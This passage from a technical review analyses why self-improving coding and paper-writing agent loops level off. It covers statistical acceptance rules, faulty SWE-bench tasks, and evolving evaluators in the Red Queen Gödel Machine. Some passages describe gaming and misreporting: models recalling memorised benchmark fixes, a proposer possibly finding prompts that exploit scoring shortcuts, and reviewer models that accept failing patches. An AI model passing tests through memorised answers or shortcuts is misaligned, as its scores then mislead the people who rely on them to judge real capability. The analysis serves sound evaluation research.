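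A less demanding method is to keep two sets of data, one for proposing changes and one for confirming them. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on an image classifier. In each round, the loop trains three copies of the current model at different learning rates and picks the best on 13,769 development images. It then compares the pick with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. In the first round, the pick was 11.7 points better on the development images and 11.9 points better on the pool, so the loop adopted it. In the second round, the pick was 0.43 points better on the development images, but on the pool it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the loop rejected a change that the simple rule of accepting any higher development score would have let through.

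### Flat because the rule is strict

A strict rule with little data makes the opposite mistake of rejecting small but real improvements. The candidate from the start of this section truly solves 54% of tasks against 50%. On 60 coin-flip tasks, the two versions differ on about 30, of which the candidate wins about 16 and loses 14. PACE would require 32 wins to make up for 14 losses, so it would almost certainly reject the candidate. More tasks would barely help. With a bet of 0.5, a loss halves $E$ while a win multiplies it by only 1.5, so $E$ tends to shrink whenever the candidate wins fewer than 63% of the decided tasks. Even with unlimited tasks, $E$ would have at most a 12% chance of ever reaching 20.

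A smaller bet suits a small gain better. If the candidate were known to win 54% of the decided tasks, the ideal bet would be 0.08, and $E$ would typically reach 20 after about 1,900 tasks. With a validation set of 60 and a proposer whose improvements are worth four points, the acceptance rule therefore keeps the curve flat, whatever the model could do. ZayxShawn's results show a mild version of this problem. When the planted improvement was worth 18 points instead of 57, PACE kept 14 of those points on average and the simple rule kept all 18.

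A guarantee for the whole run costs still more. Wu and colleagues want the chance of ever accepting a useless change to stay below 5%, however long the loop runs. They divide the 5% among the tests, and one way is to give test number $k$ the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares add up to 5%. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. In a betting test like PACE's, the tenth candidate would need an $E$ of 2,200 instead of 20, which means 19 straight wins instead of 8. So the threshold rises during the search, at the same time as the easy improvements run out.

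Wu and colleagues calculated how this affects a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons when each test can use at most 512. A one-off test of all 512 at the 5% level would accept it about 73% of the time. Their betting test, with a fixed bet of 0.2, accepts it 28.7% of the time at the 5% level and 4.6% of the time as the tenth candidate. No test with 512 comparisons could accept the tenth candidate more than 14.6% of the time. Part of the loss comes from a badly sized bet, and the rest from the shrinking share.

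They also prove that such a loop can stop accepting changes altogether. Suppose the data available for one test are limited, so that no set of results is ever more than $M$ times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. A real improvement then passes test $k$ with probability at most $M\alpha_k$, and the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most $0.05M$. If $M$ is 100, the loop accepts at most five changes on average, even if every proposal is a real improvement. It can avoid this limit only by gathering more evidence for later tests or by sharing evidence between tests.

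The strictest rule is often not the best one. In four simulated settings, Wu and colleagues compared a 5% error budget shared across all tests with a 5% error rate for each test. The shared budget cut the proportion of runs that accepted any useless change from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But it finished with a lower score in every setting and used more evaluations, and nearly all the errors it prevented came from accepting changes that had no effect. In a separate numerical exercise, a loop that accepted any change that looked better on eight comparisons made at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. It still finished at 75.8%, against 77.7% for the strict loop, which used almost nine times as many comparisons.

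*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies the shrinking budget to a coding agent, SEA. One component proposes changes to the scaffold and accepts them only if a lower bound on the gain exceeds a threshold. Sengupta warns that it may go on rejecting changes indefinitely, and in the one run that tested this component alone, it accepted nothing. That run solved 36 of 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 29 for the control, but it had used the control's configuration throughout, so the seven extra tasks were luck. With nearly all its components switched on, SEA solved 34. Sengupta credits this five-task lead over the control to the algorithms, but it is smaller than the lead the unchanged agent got by chance. Each configuration ran only once.

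An acceptance rule that rejects everything produces the same flat curve as a model at its limit. ZayxShawn's planted improvement suggests a way to tell the two apart before extending the search. A researcher can weaken the starting scaffold by perhaps 3, 6 and 12 points, then submit the repairs to the loop as if the proposer had written them. The smallest repair that the rule reliably accepts is the smallest gain the loop can reliably keep. If the rule accepts only the 12-point repair, a plateau suggests only that the proposer has stopped finding large improvements.

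## Benchmarks with few valid tasks left to solve

When scores level off because the benchmark has few valid tasks left to solve, a longer search or a better acceptance rule won't raise them.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and keeping 500 that looked sound. Scores climbed fast at first, but in the six months before February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

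The auditors examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they flagged. They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 49 of these, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 26, the tests checked for things not mentioned in the task description, and the last 7 had various other faults. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

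An agent that neither remembers nor guesses the expected details can therefore solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. The table shows how the unsolved tasks divide into valid and faulty ones as scores rise, assuming that no agent solves a faulty one.

| Score | Tasks unsolved | Valid tasks unsolved | Faulty share of the unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 318 | 21% |
| 50% | 250 | 168 | 33% |
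| 75% | 125 | 43 | 66% |
| 81% | 95 | 13 | 86% |

Between the last two rows, the score rises only 6 points, but more than two thirds of the valid unsolved tasks disappear. An apparent stall could therefore be rapid progress on the few valid tasks left. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20% to 50% during its search. At 50%, most unsolved tasks were still valid, so faulty tests probably didn't stop it unless its 200 tasks had far more than their share of faulty tests.

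The 83.6% limit is a rough figure. The auditors looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, without a comparison group of tasks it solved. If strict tests are just as common among the solved tasks, they don't always make a task hard, and some of the 82 may be solvable. The limit could also be lower, because o3 may have solved some of the other 362 tasks from memory.

Models may well have memorised some of the answers, because the tasks come from public code that AI companies use for training. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of the Django web framework introduced it. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the solutions and up to 15 turns per task to draw details out of three other models, one each from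 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced parts of some task descriptions or fixes word for word. GPT-5 could have leaked the answers to them, so a second model checked the most serious cases. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorised.

A score above 83.6% must include some faulty tasks. An agent at 90% has solved at least 32 of the 82 faulty tasks, by memory or by guessing the names and extra features that the tests require. Lower scores can include faulty tasks too. A model that scores 80% has solved 400 tasks. If 31 of those are faulty, it has solved 369 valid tasks and 49 remain. If none are faulty, only 18 valid tasks remain.

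In a scaffold search, every candidate uses the same frozen model, so memorisation alone doesn't make the curve rise. But a proposer might find a prompt that gets the model to recall published fixes, much as GPT-5 did, and the loop would count the higher score as an improvement, as it does with scoring shortcuts.

### SWE-bench Pro and the 60-task subset

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It had found that models had memorised some material from that benchmark too, but much less, and no model could recite a complete fix. In July, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro. According to the website NeuronFeed, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests accept only one specific implementation. If none of these roughly 219 tasks could be solved, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

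In Ren and colleagues' comparison, self-rewriting coding agents averaged 85.6% to 88.3% on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and one variant solved 55. If broken tasks were unsolvable, at most five of the 60 could be broken. A random sample of 60 tasks would contain about 18 broken ones, and fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would contain five or fewer.

The 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro may not be random. Ren and colleagues list the tasks without explaining how they chose them, whereas for SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot they used the 50-task subsets from the original Darwin Gödel Machine work. Of the 60 tasks, 15 come from Tutanota, an email program, and the other ten projects contribute between two and nine each. Favouring tasks known to be solvable would explain the high scores, but nothing in the paper indicates that they did this.

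Agents may also be able to pass some of the broken tasks, because Ren and colleagues gave them extra requirements, descriptions of the expected interfaces and hints about the tests wherever the benchmark supplied them. An agent told which function name to use, for example, can pass a test that requires that name. The 60 task identifiers are public, so anyone with OpenAI's list of broken tasks could count how many appear on it. Until someone does, it is only a guess that faulty tasks stopped all three methods at about 52 of 60. The 30% estimate makes that guess less likely, since agents blocked by that many broken tasks should have stopped well below 52.

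### Repairs to Terminal-Bench

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired their tasks instead of replacing them. Wang and colleagues, who used version 2.1 for their comparison with equal attempts, report that it corrects 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some had instructions that didn't match their tests, some had unsuitable limits on time or computing resources, and others depended on outside software that had since changed. So a test can lose valid tasks without anyone editing it, and an unchanged agent's score can drop as a result.

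Repairs also break comparisons between versions. An agent that levelled off on version 2.0 might score higher on 2.1 with no change to its scaffold, because some repaired tasks now accept answers they used to reject. The RELAI researchers ran their three optimizers on 22 hard tasks from version 2.0. If the faults were spread evenly, about seven of those tasks later needed repair. The number could be higher, because people usually call a task hard when agents fail it, and agents fail broken tasks more often.

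### Three tasks out of sixty

If an agent solves 57 of a test's 60 tasks, all of them valid, it scores 95% and has only three tasks left to solve. Solving one more would remove a third of its failures but add only 1.7 points to its score. If the agent has a 95% chance of solving each task, its score on a single run has a standard error of 2.8 points, so even a perfect agent would be less than two standard errors ahead.

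Acceptance rules that compare paired results fail even earlier. An exact test at the 5% level needs at least five wins with no losses, because chance alone would produce four straight wins one time in 16 (6.25%) and five one time in 32 (about 3.1%). Once the current agent solves 56 of the 60 tasks, no candidate can win five. The betting rule PACE needs eight wins without a loss, so it can't accept any candidate once the current agent solves 53 tasks, or 88.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's average score on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks is also 88.3%.

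Scoring both agents many times gives a better estimate of how often each solves the last three tasks, but the evidence still comes from only three tasks, or one if two are faulty. A 500-task benchmark with the same 95% score leaves 25 tasks unsolved, which is enough for a paired test.

### Checking for a worn-out test

An easy check is to pool the results of all runs and see which tasks have ever been solved. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 newly written software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 72.8% of the tasks at medium reasoning effort and 73.2%, 74.1% and 73.2% at the next three levels. Impossible tasks can't explain this plateau, because Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, collected both a passing and a failing attempt for every task from published attempts by three other models.

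Pooling has weaknesses. The three models made about 59 attempts per task, and a lucky guess that passes a strict test counts as much as a sound solution. With few runs, an unsolved task may just be hard. If all 64 attempts at a task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%.

Someone should then read the tasks that no run solves. For a 60-task test, this may mean reading half a dozen tasks, which would take a few hours. Mixing in some solved tasks without telling reviewers which they are helps, because reviewers who expect faults tend to find them. OpenAI's audit lacked this control. If the unsolved tasks are sound, the plateau has another cause.

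New tasks are a stronger check if the researchers run both the early and the late agents on them. The late agents will beat those from the start of the plateau if the old test had worn out, but not if the search had stopped making progress. The new tasks need checking too, as OpenAI found within five months with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI also advises writing tasks privately, since published ones end up in training data.

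Graded scores can show differences that pass/fail scores hide. Iacob and colleagues picked the most nearly correct patch for each task from the failed DeepSWE attempts, and these patches passed 91% of the tests on average. Counting the share of tests passed would let a loop detect when an agent is getting closer to a solution, as graded feedback did in the games. But a high share can overstate progress, because many of the tests check that old features still work, and an agent that changes nothing would pass those.

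### Letting the evaluator evolve

In a blog post about their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues make the general argument that self-improvement stalls because the test limits how good the agent can become. The loop keeps only candidates that score higher, so once every strong candidate gets about the same score, the loop has no basis for choosing among them.

This is true of what the loop can select, but not entirely true of what the agent can do. A tool that an agent built to pass one test can also help with tasks the test never covered. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent doubled its starting score on another benchmark. Many searches also stall while their tests still have plenty of valid, unsolved tasks. The argument fits best where the only evaluator is another language model.

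Iacob and colleagues showed this with agents that write scientific papers. When a fixed reviewer model judged the papers throughout the search, it accepted all 75 of the final writer's validation papers. Real conferences had rejected half of the human-written papers in the same data. With the score at 100%, the benchmark could not measure any later improvement.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluators along with the agents. Each program in its archive contains both, and a search in the style of the Huxley-Gödel Machine edits these programs. The search runs in epochs, and the evaluator stays fixed within each one so that scores are comparable. At the end of an epoch, the system tests other evaluators from the archive on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. It replaces the current evaluator only if another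 one does better on the anchor.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, which also serves to rank the agents:

$$BB = \text{Quantile}_{0.05}\big[\text{Beta}(1+S,\;1+F)\big]$$

$S$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong judgements, and the formula gives a value that the true accuracy probably exceeds. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, and one that is right on 75 of 100 gets about 0.67. The second gets a higher value despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more examples. This partly guards against the winner's curse.

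After an evaluator is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on it and re-scores old agents only when the search returns to them. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed when the evaluator changed. To limit re-scoring, the system allows replacements only at checkpoints, and the gap between checkpoints doubles each time. In a search of 12,288 evaluations, re-scoring adds at most about 25,000 more. Re-scoring everything after every evaluation would add about 75 million.

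### Results of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

On DeepSWE, the evolving evaluator was a code reviewer that judged patches alongside the benchmark's own tests. Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a baseline that ran the same kind of search without an evolving reviewer, using GPT-6 Astra for both. At low reasoning effort, the new system's best agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the baseline's solved 21 (75.0%). Each result came from a single search, and evaluation noise could easily produce a difference of two tasks. On 166 held-out Polyglot exercises, the new system solved 119 and the baseline 116.

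The Red Queen system's evolving evaluator didn't prevent a plateau on DeepSWE. The system generated its best agent after 20% of the tokens it used in total, and the rival search after 17%. Neither produced a better agent in the remaining budget, about four fifths of the total, although Iacob and colleagues report that the rival levelled off while their system kept improving.

The reviewer is also an unlikely source of the lead. The system had replaced the reviewer three times before it generated the best agent, and every reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues say these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The final reviewer was better at telling good patches from bad, but it accepted only 35% of the patches that passed. Another explanation for the lead, if it is real, is that the agent and the reviewer share code.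 Of the accepted code changes, 83% affected shared parts or both roles, so work on the reviewer may have improved the agent directly.

The gains were larger in paper writing, where there is no test to run. A panel of four reviewer models accepted 21.8% of the papers by the rival's writer and 38.8% of those by the Red Queen writer at a similar search cost. A longer search raised the Red Queen writer's rate to 40.5%. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but with that reviewer excluded, the writer from the longer search still led by 43.7% to 25.7%. No human reviewer read the papers.

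On Olympiad mathematics, the best proof writer scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the rival search and 4.07 for a hand-built system. The panel again included a grader from the same search as the proof writer. Without that grader, the proof writer scored 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08. The standard errors are about 0.4 points, so these scores don't reliably rank the three.

Another experiment changed the tasks but not the scorer's role. Agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and one version of the search added obstacles in stages. The final test was a new skill, jumping. Across five searches each, the staged version averaged 0.365 and the version with fixed tasks averaged 0.306. All five staged searches produced a robot that jumped, as did three of the five with fixed tasks. If the stages made no difference, both failures would still occur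 in the fixed-task searches by chance about one time in five.

In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge news item, the team describes the work as preliminary and says longer searches are needed to see how far it scales.

### Comparing scores after the test has moved

When an evaluator evolves, its scores from different epochs don't measure the same thing. A best-so-far curve is only meaningful if the scoring function stays the same. If it changes, a writer whose acceptance rate falls from 100% to 60% may have improved, and the highest score on the curve may have come from the most lenient reviewer rather than the best writer.

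Iacob and colleagues accept this and limit what they compare. Coding agents have executable tests and evaluators have the anchor, so their scores can be compared across the whole run. Paper writers and proof writers have neither, so each epoch has its own winner, and fixed outside judges score the winners after the search. Deleting old scores keeps the search from mixing the two kinds of evidence, but scores from separate epochs still can't be joined into one curve.

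In their blog post, Iacob and colleagues concede that the anchor also limits the evaluator to what the known examples can measure. In one paper-reviewing run, the reviewer was right on 52 of 57 anchor examples, so a better reviewer could get at most five more right. They suggest adding other goals and keeping the anchor as a safeguard. They tried this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI-written papers at about the same rate, around 30%, whereas the rival search's reviewer had favoured the AI-written ones. But it was less accurate on human papers, at 80% compared with 88% for the rival's reviewer.

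Faults in the anchor also carry over to the DeepSWE reviewers. They learn from patches that failed the benchmark's tests, and Iacob and colleagues chose the ones closest to passing. If any of those tests are too strict, like some OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, some of the rejected patches are correct, and the loop will favour reviewers that reject correct code.

Using a fixed judge at the end of a search doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on the judge. Acceptance rates for papers from the longest Red Queen search ranged from 5% to 86% across four reviewers.
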